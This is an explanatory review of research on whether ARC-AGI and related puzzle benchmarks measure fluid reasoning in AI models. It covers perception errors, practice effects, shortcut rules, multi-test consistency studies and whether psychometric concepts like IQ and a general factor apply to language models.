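Because the puzzles were the same, the difficulty of the rules can't explain o3's drop of more than 70 points. With pictures, the models often got even the size of the grid wrong. More reasoning didn't substantially help o3 with pictures, but Python did, probably because it let o3 use image-processing software to measure the grid.

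Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state each puzzle's rule in words. With pictures and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but drew the correct grid for only 29.2%. Gemini stated the rule for 23.5% and drew the correct grid for 5.8%. When a model stated the rule but drew the wrong grid, it had seen enough to find the rule but not enough to draw the answer exactly. But o3 missed the intended rule in most puzzles, so misreading the picture probably affected its search for the rule as well as its drawing.

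These results concern images, but Beger and colleagues point out that nearly all ARC evaluations, including ARC Prize's, give models text. Poor image perception therefore can't explain the low official scores of early language models. Perception could explain them only if models also have trouble recognizing shapes in rows of digits.

### Describing the picture first

Wang and colleagues argue that perception accounts for most of the gap between people and AI on ARC, but they overlook this difference and assume that most leading models take the test as pictures. Their experiment is still one of the clearest attempts to measure how much misreading matters when models are given pictures.

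In one experiment, a model described each picture without seeing the others, so that no description could hint at the rule connecting them. The model then received the pictures together with the descriptions and tried to solve the puzzle. On Mini-ARC, a set of ARC-type puzzles with smaller grids, GPT-4o's score rose from 8% to 20%. On Bongard-LOGO, where the solver decides which of two groups a drawing belongs to, it rose from 62% to 73%.

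On a third test, ACRE, models must work out which objects make a board light up. LLaVA-1.5, a weak model, scored 22% with pictures alone, and GPT-4o scored 93%. When GPT-4o described the pictures and LLaVA-1.5 reasoned from the descriptions, the pair scored 82.5%. Most of the difference between the two models on this test therefore came from how well they perceived the pictures.

Wang and colleagues then read through the models' explanations and attributed about 80% of failures to perception. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. These are their counts for 50 Mini-ARC puzzles in each condition:

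| | Misread a grid | Read the grids correctly but reasoned wrongly | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures alone | 39 | 5 | 6 |
| Pictures and descriptions | 24 | 13 | 13 |

With descriptions, GPT-4o misread fewer grids but made 13 reasoning errors instead of 5. Misreading a grid prevents a proper test of the model's reasoning, so the first row probably undercounts reasoning errors. When GPT-4o read the grids correctly, it solved about half the puzzles in both conditions: 6 of 11 without descriptions and 13 of 26 with them. Perfect vision might therefore have raised its score to around 50%, or less if the puzzles it read correctly were the easier ones. That would be far above 8%, but many reasoning failures would remain.

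*Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) also finds both perception and reasoning errors in a broader test of visual reasoning. Together they made up about 90% of the mistakes, and the reasoning errors came mainly from choosing the wrong rule or inventing an inference.

### A network that treats ARC as vision

If rows of digits hide the shapes in a grid, a network designed for images should have an advantage. For *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) built such a network, VARC, with 18 million parameters and no training on text. They trained it on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and extra examples generated from them, then used test-time training on each new puzzle.

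VARC places each grid on a larger canvas, at a random position and scale, and reads the canvas in two-by-two-pixel patches. In training, the red cell in the row-filling puzzle might be one pixel in a corner or a block of nine near the middle, so the network has to learn to treat it as the same cell at any size or position. The network also receives each patch's row and column, so vertical neighbours are as close as horizontal ones.

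VARC solved 54.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, and several networks combined reached 60.4%, about the average for online workers. Without the visual features, the same type of network solved about 27%. Adding information about rows and columns raised the score by about 16 points, and adding the canvas raised it by another 11.5. The network therefore learned the same puzzles much more easily when its design suited pictures.

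VARC solved 8.3% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and the combination solved 11.1%. Better vision apparently helped little when several rules interacted, although VARC had trained only on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Language models later passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, so a system doesn't need an image network to solve these puzzles.

### Elementary questions

Vision was still a weak point for the best models in late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

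The AI model Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the errors, and a second model attributed almost the same share of them to perception, 72%. But 58% of the questions included an image, so vision would have accounted for a large share of errors even if models had found every kind of question equally hard. Kelly and colleagues also deliberately included questions that some model had already failed.

Kelly and colleagues' results on reasoning effort are more informative. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model passes a group only if it answers every variant correctly on all four tries. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its pass rate fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on the mathematical and algorithmic groups, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on the visual groups. If the visual errors had come from careless reasoning, more reasoning should have corrected more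 of them.

People did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical and algorithmic ones, while models did the reverse. People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. The format of a test that presents logic in pictures would therefore favor people over models.

But only four of the exam's 136 groups require the solver to find a rule from examples and apply it, so it isn't a test of fluid reasoning. Many of the errors involved partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, which are harder to make out than the flat coloured cells of an ARC grid.

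### Did perception limit ARC-AGI-3 scores?

ARC Prize argues that perception doesn't explain why models fail at ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-3* states that the games should challenge reasoning rather than perception, which is one reason they wait for the player to move. Its main evidence is the Duke harness result, which shows only that Claude Opus 4.6 could read one of the games.

The results for GPT-6 Astra are stronger evidence because they cover all 55 semi-private games. The harness that raised its scores to nearly 100% changed what Astra kept in memory but not the grids it was given. So an inability to read the grids can't have caused Astra's earlier failures.

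*VISTA* (2026) tested the format directly with a harness that shows the model images and lets it look back at earlier ones. On the 25 public games, the model scored about the same with images as with text grids, but it took fewer actions and used far fewer tokens with images. For a capable model, format seems to affect efficiency more than score.

Contrary to ARC Prize, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes most cases of running out of actions to misreading the scene rather than to poor planning. As part of its evidence, it compares nine ways to present the opening frames of two games, ls20 and r11l. With a plain list of coordinates, the model scored 3 out of 28 for understanding the scene and mistook the gauge that shows the remaining moves for decoration. With a short briefing on the scene, it scored 25.

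Two opening frames are a small sample, and a better description of the first frame doesn't guarantee a win. Recognising the gauge is also a doubtful example of perception. A person can clearly see a coloured bar at the edge of the screen without knowing what it is for, and learns its purpose by watching it shrink with each move. A briefing that explains how the parts of a scene relate may leave the AI with less of the modelling that the game is meant to test.

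### Is seeing part of fluid reasoning?

One answer is that perception is a separate ability, and a test of reasoning should keep it out of the score. A person who fails Raven's without glasses and passes with them hasn't become better at reasoning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) takes this approach and divides intelligence into separate abilities. It lists even text perception separately, and describes it as an easier version of reading because the model doesn't have to pick out letters and words from an image. ARC-AGI's design also fits this answer, since it assumes the solver already has the notion of an object.

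The other answer is that finding the relevant objects is often the hardest part of finding the rule. Suppose a grid contains a red square touching a blue one. They are one object if the rule moves whole shapes, but two if it sorts by colour. The solver can't tell which from that grid alone, and has to compare the demonstrations, try one grouping and drop it if it fails. The students in Carpenter and colleagues' study often failed at this step on Raven's problems with misleading cues, and nobody would blame their eyesight for that.

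Some errors are failures of perception and others are failures of reasoning. Getting the size of a grid wrong or counting eleven circles as nine is a failure of perception, because the correct reading doesn't depend on the rule. The correct grouping does depend on the rule, so choosing the wrong one is a failure of reasoning. Most of the errors that Kelly and colleagues classify as visual seem to be perceptual in this sense, as are the wrong grid sizes in Beger and colleagues' study. Wang and colleagues count any failure to identify objects properly as perceptual, so the 80% they attribute to perception may include some wrong groupings.

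Presenting puzzles as text removes some of these errors, but not all. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, gave open models 1,600 new puzzles as text. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid or object, but only 36% on "same or different" puzzles and 33% on counting puzzles, which required recognising and comparing objects. It may have failed to pick out the objects from the digits, or picked them out but compared them wrongly. Testing it on the same puzzles with the objects already listed would help to show which.

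## Can a model give right answers without having found the rule?

Although misreading a grid can make a model look worse at reasoning than it is, a model can also look better than it is if it has practised on thousands of similar puzzles or found a different rule that happens to give the same answer. An ARC-AGI score depends only on the output grid, so it doesn't show whether either has happened.

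### Practising on millions of puzzles

Even though ARC-AGI's scoring puzzles are hidden, a developer can have a model invent, solve and check millions of similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a process in which the model does this and then trains on the reasoning that led to its correct answers.

Suppose a hidden puzzle requires extending a coloured cell down its column until it meets a grey wall. If a model has practised filling rows, filling columns and stopping at walls, it only has to recognise a combination of familiar parts, even though it has never seen this puzzle.

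According to ARC Prize, training on similar puzzles works only because reasoning models can already adapt to puzzles somewhat unlike those in their training data. A model that could only retrieve stored patterns would need training puzzles much closer to the test puzzles. High scores after such training would therefore still show some fluid reasoning, though less than if the puzzles had been unfamiliar.

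The evidence that this has happened is indirect. Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code unprompted, but the public puzzles have been online since 2019, so it could have learned the code without any special training. *ARC Prize 2025* says the foundation can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or measure how much it helped.

OpenAI's o3 is a clearer case, because OpenAI had trained the preview version on public ARC puzzles, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported. The released version was not trained directly on ARC and scored much lower. The gap may not be due to the training puzzles alone. ARC Prize's *analyzing o3 with arc agi* notes that the released model also had less computing power for each answer and that OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It had also probably been exposed to some ARC material indirectly.

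### Is practice unfair?

Because the private puzzles are still unseen, models can't have remembered the answers, but they can still have had the kind of practice that ARC Prize describes, which never involves those puzzles. A defender of the scores can reply that people also do better on tests they have practised for.

The second point is true of people who take Raven's, but the amounts of practice differ greatly. ARC-AGI-2's human testers had a tutorial and a 90-minute session. At their average of 2.7 minutes a puzzle, a million puzzles would take a person about 22 years of full-time work. After that much practice, the person's results would no longer be good evidence of how people handle unfamiliar problems.

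Researchers can estimate how much a model relies on familiarity by changing something that shouldn't affect a puzzle's difficulty. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in ARC's files with symbols such as "&" and "@", leaving the puzzles otherwise the same. They gave both versions of the public evaluation puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, twice each. With symbols, its average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

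Beger and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the usual digits, meaning it had learned habits that work only with them. Symbols may also be harder to read in a large grid. Replacing digits with symbols lowered GPT-4's score on the digit matrices by only two points, but those grids had just nine cells. Even if familiarity with the digits explains the whole drop, GPT-5.2 still solved about two thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without them. The test also can't detect practice on the rules themselves, which would help whether the puzzles used digits or symbols.

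New puzzles are a stronger check on that kind of practice. Mondorf and colleagues found that eight open models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31% on their 1,600 new puzzles about the same concepts. Some of the gap may be because the new puzzles are harder. In the new counting puzzles, for example, the solver usually has to draw the count as stripes over the original grid, whereas in the old ones the solver typically had to draw a separate bar.

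### Finding a different rule

Even without practice, a model can get the right answer with the wrong rule. In the row-filling puzzle, the solver must extend a coloured cell across its row. When the grid is given as text, black is 0 and every other colour is a higher number. A model could therefore use the rule "find the largest number and write it across its row", which fits all three demonstrations and gives the right answer to the test. This rule would fail on a grid with a blue cell (1) on a grey background (5), where a person would still see a coloured cell on a plain background.

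Beger and colleagues looked for rules like this by asking models to state their rule along with the output grid. They used the 480 ConceptARC puzzles and three reasoning models from 2025, and sorted the rules into three kinds:

- **Intended**: the rule uses the idea that the puzzle's designers had in mind.
- **Unintended**: the rule fits every demonstration but uses some other pattern.
- **Incorrect**: the rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

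One researcher classified each rule, another reviewed the classification, and the team discussed any disagreements. As a check, four team members independently classified the same 192 rules. Any two agreed on about 85% of the rules, well above chance.

The rules that models state are reasonable evidence of how they arrived at their answers, although a model might solve a puzzle one way and describe another. The stated rule matched the grid the model drew in over 90% of cases, even when the grid was wrong.

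Some unintended rules were ingenious. In one puzzle, shapes overlap like sheets of paper, and the solver must find the bottom one. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This usually works, because the shapes on top hide parts of the bottom one. It would fail if the top shape were a hollow frame.

In another puzzle, the solver had to pick the colour in the middle of a line. Claude looked for the numbers that appeared least often, sorted them and took the second smallest, which happened to be correct.

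This table shows the rules that came with correct grids. The models received the puzzles as text and could run Python code, while people saw pictures.

| Stated rule | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 72.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Unintended | 20.9% | 19.7% | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| Incorrect | 6.3% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 4.1% |
| Missing or unclear | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 18.8% |

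About 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct grids, and 19% of Claude's, came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure for people was about 7%, but almost a fifth of their rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since most of the rules people stated clearly were the intended ones, but the real gap between people and o3 could be smaller than the measured gap of about 20 percentage points.

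o3 both drew the correct grid and stated the intended rule on 55% of all puzzles. People did both on between 54% and 68%, depending on how unclear rules are counted. By this measure, o3 may have been close to people, while Gemini and Claude were at about 44%.

### How much do unintended rules matter?

A model that finds an unintended rule hasn't necessarily failed to reason. A few demonstrations always allow more than one rule, and finding a complicated one that fits them all takes some work. Beger and colleagues point to a difference in the concepts that models and people use, rather than calling these rules mistakes. In stating their rules, people mentioned objects, shapes and lines much more often than models did, while models tended to mention cells, rows and values.

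Unintended rules often fail on the test grid. Given the tasks as text, o3 stated about 137 rules that fitted the demonstrations but weren't the intended ones. Around 61 of these, a little under half, gave a wrong output on a single test grid. The other 76 or so gave the right output and counted as successes.

Writing colours as digits clearly encourages some of the shortcuts, since colours in a picture have no numerical order. People might use the same shortcuts if they were given rows of digits; Beger and colleagues didn't test this. But even when o3 worked from pictures, 30% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, slightly more than with text. The model may have used Python to turn the pictures back into numbers.

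When given the tasks as pictures, models also made the opposite error, stating the intended rule more often than they drew the correct grid. A score based on grids alone can therefore overrate a model when it works from text and underrate it when it works from pictures.

A model may also find the intended rule on one attempt and a shortcut on the next. When Beger and colleagues gave the models 48 puzzles three times each, the rules a model stated for a puzzle fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

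### Testing a rule on more grids

If one test grid misses about half of the shortcuts, more grids should catch more of them. Mondorf and colleagues gave each of their new puzzles ten test grids instead of the usual one to three. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

Some of those failures are probably slips. A model that knew the rule but had a 10% chance of a mistake on each grid would solve all ten only 35% of the time. A few puzzles might also have been ambiguous, although the researchers checked each one by hand. On 69% of the puzzles, at least one model solved each of the ten grids.

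Another experiment suggests that learning only part of the rule was also a cause, at least for one small network. VARC, which treats ARC as a vision problem, solved all ten test grids on 2% of the puzzles when it learned each puzzle from its three demonstrations. When Mondorf and colleagues gave it 24, it solved all ten on 58%.

Mondorf and colleagues also found evidence that models represent more than surface patterns. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity just after it had read each puzzle's demonstrations. In 73% of comparisons, two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, produced more similar activity than two that required different operations. Chance would be 50%. The figure was still 72% when they compared only puzzles whose grids looked alike. This suggests that the model's activity reflects the kind of change a puzzle involves, though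 the researchers haven't shown that the model uses this information to solve the puzzle.

Yang and colleagues tested 11 models for the same weakness with their benchmark, DRE-Bench, which varies one feature of a puzzle while keeping its rule. The benchmark has 36 tasks at four levels, and none of the models was newer than early 2025.

| Level | What the rules involve | o1 | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek-R1 |
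|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size, count and shape | 62.5% | 58.8% | 57.9% |
| 2 | Moving, rotating and reflecting | 58.9% | 58.4% | 62.8% |
| 3 | Sorting, categories and planning | 28.9% | 44.1% | 35.6% |
| 4 | Gravity, reflection of light and expansion | 2.7% | 8.0% | 0.5% |

On the planning tasks, most models could plan one step but failed when a plan needed two. Yang and colleagues argue that a model whose accuracy falls as a task gets more complex may not have mastered its rule. This standard is too strict, because longer tasks also give more chances to make a mistake. People make more errors on Raven's as the number of rules rises, but we don't infer from this that they fail to understand the rules. The lowest scores are also hard to interpret, because the fourth level draws on knowledge of physics.

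The results for moving a shape are easier to interpret, because the direction can change without making the task longer. A solver with a general notion of moving a shape should do about equally well in every direction. DeepSeek-R1 came close, scoring between 85% and 95%. Claude 3.7 got 95% right when the shape moved down and 82% when it moved up, but only 48% for left and 44% for right. The smaller model o3-mini did better on horizontal moves than vertical ones, scoring 34% for left and 39% for right, against 20% for down and 8% for up.

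### Five uses of one rule

Someone who knows the rule for filling a row can also explain it or spot a grid that breaks it. *PotARCin*, a 2026 study by some of the ConceptARC researchers, tests whether models can do such things too. Its name comes from "Potemkin understanding", Marina Mancoridis and colleagues' term for cases in which a model answers questions about a concept correctly but fails at closely related tasks that anyone who understood the concept could do.

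A model sees the demonstrations for an ARC puzzle and takes five tests. For the row-filling puzzle, they would look like this:

1. **Define**: write a Python program that fills the row. The program has to work on the original puzzle, about 250 stored examples and 50 new ones.
2. **Classify**: look at five pairs of grids and say which follow the rule. One pair might fill the column instead. The model has to judge all five correctly.
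3. **Generate**: make up a new pair of grids that follows the rule.
4. **Edit**: repair a pair that breaks the rule, without changing more than 70% of the cells in either grid.
5. **Invert**: given a grid with a full green row, supply an input that would produce it. The green cell could be anywhere in that row, so several answers are right.

Each puzzle has one program that generates valid examples and another that applies the rule, so a computer can mark all five tests. Some of the wrong pairs in the classification test are mistakes people made in a study by LeGris and colleagues.

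The researchers gave five models the five tests, plus the ordinary task of drawing the output, on all 400 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 training set, and ran everything twice.

| Model | Draw output | Define | Classify | Generate | Edit | Invert | All five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 88.0% | 85.8% | 88.2% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 83.8% | 77.2% | 84.0% | 85.1% | 46.6% |
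| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 63.5% | 71.8% | 79.6% | 85.8% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 71.5% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 91.0% | 37.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 56.6% | 42.4% | 64.6% | 68.6% | 76.6% | 20.6% |

The three proprietary models drew the right output for 84% to 89% of the puzzles, but the five models passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of them. The models also ranked differently on the two measures. Kimi was the worst at drawing outputs but passed all five tests nearly twice as often as MiniMax, and about as often as Claude.

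### Why five passes are harder than one

Requiring five passes lowers a score even if each test is no harder than drawing the output. If results are independent, a model that passes each test 80% of the time will pass all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A model that understands every rule but gets one answer in twenty wrong will pass all five 77% of the time.

To allow for this, *PotARCin* multiplies each model's five pass rates together. The result, its independence baseline, is the score to expect if passing one test had no bearing on passing another. For Gemini, it is:

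0.792 × 0.759 × 0.880 × 0.858 × 0.882 = 0.40

Gemini's actual score was 58%, and every other model also beat its baseline, by 7 to 18 points. We should expect this if some puzzles are easier than others, because a model will tend to pass every test on an easy puzzle and fail several on a hard one.

At the other extreme, if Gemini's failures had overlapped as much as possible, it would have passed all five tests on 76% of puzzles, its score on classification, the worst of the five. Its actual five-test score was 31 points below its output score. Of those points, 13 arise because classification was harder for it than drawing the output, and the other 18 because it failed different tests on different puzzles.

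Those scattered failures could mean that a model can use a rule in one way but not another, or they could be ordinary inconsistency. The researchers tried to distinguish these explanations using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given all five tests once each, and in 20.2% when given a single test five times.

Using different tests therefore revealed more failures than repeating one test, but repetition alone would have revealed most of them. The difference also depends heavily on the generation test. Without it, the figures were nearly the same, at 15.0% and 14.4%.

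### Contradicting a correct program

*PotARCin* also compares each model's Python program with its other answers. When the program was correct on the original puzzle but another answer was wrong, the program and that answer agreed only 21% of the time. The study treats this as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly.

Low agreement is almost inevitable here, though, because a wrong answer will usually conflict with a correct program. The frequency of the wrong answers is more informative. Across the five models, those that had written a correct program still failed to generate a valid new example 16% of the time and failed to invert the rule 10% of the time.

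These errors are less surprising given that each test took place in a new conversation, where the model didn't have its earlier program and had to work out the rule again from the demonstrations. As the ConceptARC study found, it might arrive at a different rule the second time. Giving the model its own program and asking it to generate or invert an example would show whether it can use a rule it has already found.

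None of GPT-5.4's programs for the 20 puzzles it had passed failed when tested on up to 10,000 additional grids. But when the researchers gave GPT-5.4 ten new versions of the other tests, it failed at least one version on 15 of the 20 puzzles. It had found rules that worked very widely on these puzzles, but it didn't find or apply them reliably.

### Fifty new puzzles

The ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles have been public for years, and Anthropic reportedly used them to train Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers therefore wrote 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC, which they judge to be between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty.

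| Model | Draw output | All five tests | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17% | 2% | 0.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 24% | 1% | 0.0% |

Scores fell on every test, most of all on writing a program, where the best model scored 25%. About 85% of the failed programs ran but produced at least one wrong grid, so the main problem was finding the rule, not coding it. Models were also poor at spotting plausible mistakes, accepting 47% to 71% of the wrong outputs that people had made.

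The scores could have fallen because the puzzles were unfamiliar, harder, or both, and nobody has measured how hard P-ARC is for people. The researchers kept a puzzle if at least one team member other than its author could solve it, but they didn't have any people take the five tests. A person who had a 60% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would pass all five on only 8% of the puzzles, which was Claude's score. The scores of 1% to 8% show that the models were unreliable, but not that people would have done better.

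The models also ran at low reasoning effort, although Claude had a large allowance for thinking. The low effort probably affected their scores, because the share of older puzzles on which Claude passed all five tests fell from 38% to 22% without any thinking allowance. Later models may do much better, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

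## Does a score mean the same thing in a model as in a person?

A person who can multiply two eight-digit numbers mentally is probably good with numbers in general, because the two abilities usually occur together in people. A pocket calculator does the same multiplication faster, but nobody would expect it to solve a word problem.

Psychologists use intelligence tests to infer how people will do on other tasks. A school psychologist might give a child Raven's because children who do well on it also tend to do well on other reasoning tests and, to a lesser extent, on vocabulary. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites research linking the general factor to job performance, education and health. A percentile is informative because psychologists know how people with similar percentiles do in these other areas. All of that knowledge comes from testing people, so it may not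 hold for language models.

### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if it works the same way in two groups, so that equally able members of either group can expect the same scores. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a standard formula for the score on a test item:

score = α + λ × ability + random error

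Here α is the score that someone with zero ability would get, and λ, the loading, is how much the score rises with ability. Suppose three groups of pupils take the same arithmetic test, written in English. The numbers are invented, and ability runs from 0 to 100.

| Group | Expected score | At ability 50 | At ability 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 20 + 0.6 × ability | 50 | 80 |
| Learners of English | 0 + 0.6 × ability | 30 | 60 |
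| Pupils who memorised the answers | 90 + 0 × ability | 90 | 90 |

The test ranks the learners correctly among themselves but makes them look worse at arithmetic than equally able native speakers. For the pupils who memorised the answers, it doesn't measure arithmetic at all. A language model that misreads a grid is much like the learners, and one trained on the test items is like the pupils who memorised.

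Sühr and colleagues compare giving a model a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. If the monitor showed zero, nobody would conclude that the robot was dead. The comparison is a reason not to read too much into a model's low scores, as well as its high ones.

Researchers can check for invariance by estimating α and λ separately in each group and comparing them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a similar check on a standard personality questionnaire, in which models' answers did not show the five traits that people's answers do. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and in some cases they were related to behavior in the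 opposite direction from the one expected.

These results are only indirect evidence about Raven's or ARC-AGI, because a model can describe itself in any way on a questionnaire, whereas a matrix has a right answer that the model has to find somehow.

### What would an IQ of 130 mean?

The IQ scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a person with an IQ of 130 scores higher than about 98% of people the same age. Anyone can convert a model's raw score to an IQ using the norms for people, but a model has no age to determine which age group's norms apply. The same raw score on Raven's puts a younger child at a much higher percentile than an older one, so the model's IQ depends heavily on the age group chosen.

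For an IQ of 130 to mean the same in a model as in a person, the items would also have to measure the same ability in both, under comparable conditions, and the score would have to predict the same things. A model with that IQ should do about as well on other mental tests as people with the same score.

The models in Abdelkarim and colleagues' study don't meet that last condition. Every model scored zero on counting overlapping shapes, which would be very unlikely for a person who matched the best model on the text questions. A model's IQ can accurately show how it compares with people on one set of questions and still be a poor guide to what else it can do.

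### A general factor in models

Scores on different tests correlate more strongly among models than among people. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), took the scores of 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They chose 12 tests to represent fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialised knowledge.

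All the correlations between tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73. Ilić and Gignac put the usual figure for people at 0.45 to 0.50, and Stankov's estimate was lower. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the differences between models. The tests' correlations with this factor, called loadings, ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 and averaged 0.81. A set of questions on algebra and statistics had the highest loading.

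Ilić and Gignac expected a separate factor for each of the four abilities. They found only one besides the general factor, and it combined reading with specialised knowledge. This is weak evidence against a distinct fluid ability in models, because none of the tests measured fluid ability well. Two of the three "fluid" tests were school mathematics problems. In the third, HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, such as what a woman does next when her dog runs away from a bath.

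Scores on the three tests were not all closely correlated. HellaSwag correlated 0.95 with a reading test, but only 0.45 and 0.58 with the two mathematics tests. A test named after a human ability may not measure that ability in models.

Because few problems are clearly new to a model, Ilić and Gignac considered whether their factor reflects ability or achievement (expertise acquired in training). They left the question open, although Krakauer says they decided on achievement.

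Other studies have found a dominant factor. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of science, coding and mathematics. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and the benchmarks' loadings on it ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70% and finds that up to three factors are distinguishable from chance.

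### Size, date and training

A common factor in test scores doesn't have to reflect a common ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary, arithmetic and shoe size would all correlate, because all three increase with age. For models, release date, size or training data could have the same effect as age.

Krakauer tested the effect of release date with 19 models that had scores on the same five benchmarks. One factor explained 90% of the variation in scores. After Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, that factor still explained 77%, so it isn't just a result of newer models being better at everything. But 19 models is a small sample, and many were trained on overlapping text. Their developers also knew the benchmarks and worked to raise scores on them.

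Krakauer also saw hints that, after reasoning models arrived in late 2024, scores on competition mathematics and hard science questions began to separate from scores on tests that rely more on recall. This resembles the distinction between fluid reasoning and crystallised knowledge, but the analysis of that period covered only four models, too few to establish a second factor.

Larger models also tended to score higher on the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's sample. The correlation with number of parameters was 0.54, and most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. That factor disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for size separately. By contrast, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) identifies eight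 factors and finds that, on seven of them, the best models were fairly small ones whose training closely matched the skill.

Even if size explains the general factor across models, larger models may still be more capable, just as older children are better at both vocabulary and arithmetic. But the factor doesn't show that the models' scores depend on a single ability, any more than the correlation in children shows that vocabulary and arithmetic do.

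Training for a particular test can also break the correlation between scores on that test and other abilities. The Tiny Recursive Model did far better on ARC-AGI-1 than GPT-4o did when answering directly, but it can't read a sentence. We wouldn't expect a person who did that much better than another on puzzles to have no language.

### Three tests from neuropsychology

Haznitrama and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks overlap too much to show which basic abilities a model lacks, so they built NeuroCognition, which consists of three tests adapted from tests psychologists use with people. They ran it on only ten models, while their factor analysis covered 156.

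The first test used Raven-type matrices, presented as text and as pictures. The second was a spatial memory test in which the model opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token. Each new token appears in a box that hasn't yet held one, and reopening a box that can't contain it lowers the score. The third was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the model matches cards by colour, shape or number and is told only whether each match was right. The rule changes without warning after five correct matches in a row.

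These are some of the results, using the easier versions of the memory and card tests. A perfect memory score is 1.

| Model | Matrices, pictures | Memory, text | Memory, pictures | Cards, text | Cards, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.9% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.3% | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| GLM 4.6V | 35.7% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

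Qwen was the best of the ten models at picture matrices, but it almost completely failed the memory test with pictures. GPT-5 did the reverse. Qwen often named boxes that didn't exist, and it had a perfect score when the boxes were described in text, so its low score with pictures doesn't necessarily show a poor memory. As with the learners of English, the format may have hidden the ability the test was meant to measure.

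People's 81% on the picture matrices was measured in a study, but the human standards for the other two tests are theoretical. Haznitrama and colleagues calculated that a healthy person who reasoned carefully should score 1 on the memory test and at least 0.71 on the easier card test. Real people get distracted, so comparing a model with those figures isn't quite the same as comparing it with people.

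Across the ten models, the average NeuroCognition score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average score on 11 standard benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that their tests are related to general capability but also measure distinct abilities. They acknowledge that they assumed, rather than showed, that the tests measure the same abilities in models as in people.

### What does an ARC score predict?

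Haznitrama and colleagues also found that scores on the picture matrices correlated 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2 scores but only 0.09 with the average of the standard benchmarks. We would expect this if Raven-type matrices and ARC-AGI both measured something that other benchmarks miss. But the ARC-AGI-2 correlation is based on only six models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99.

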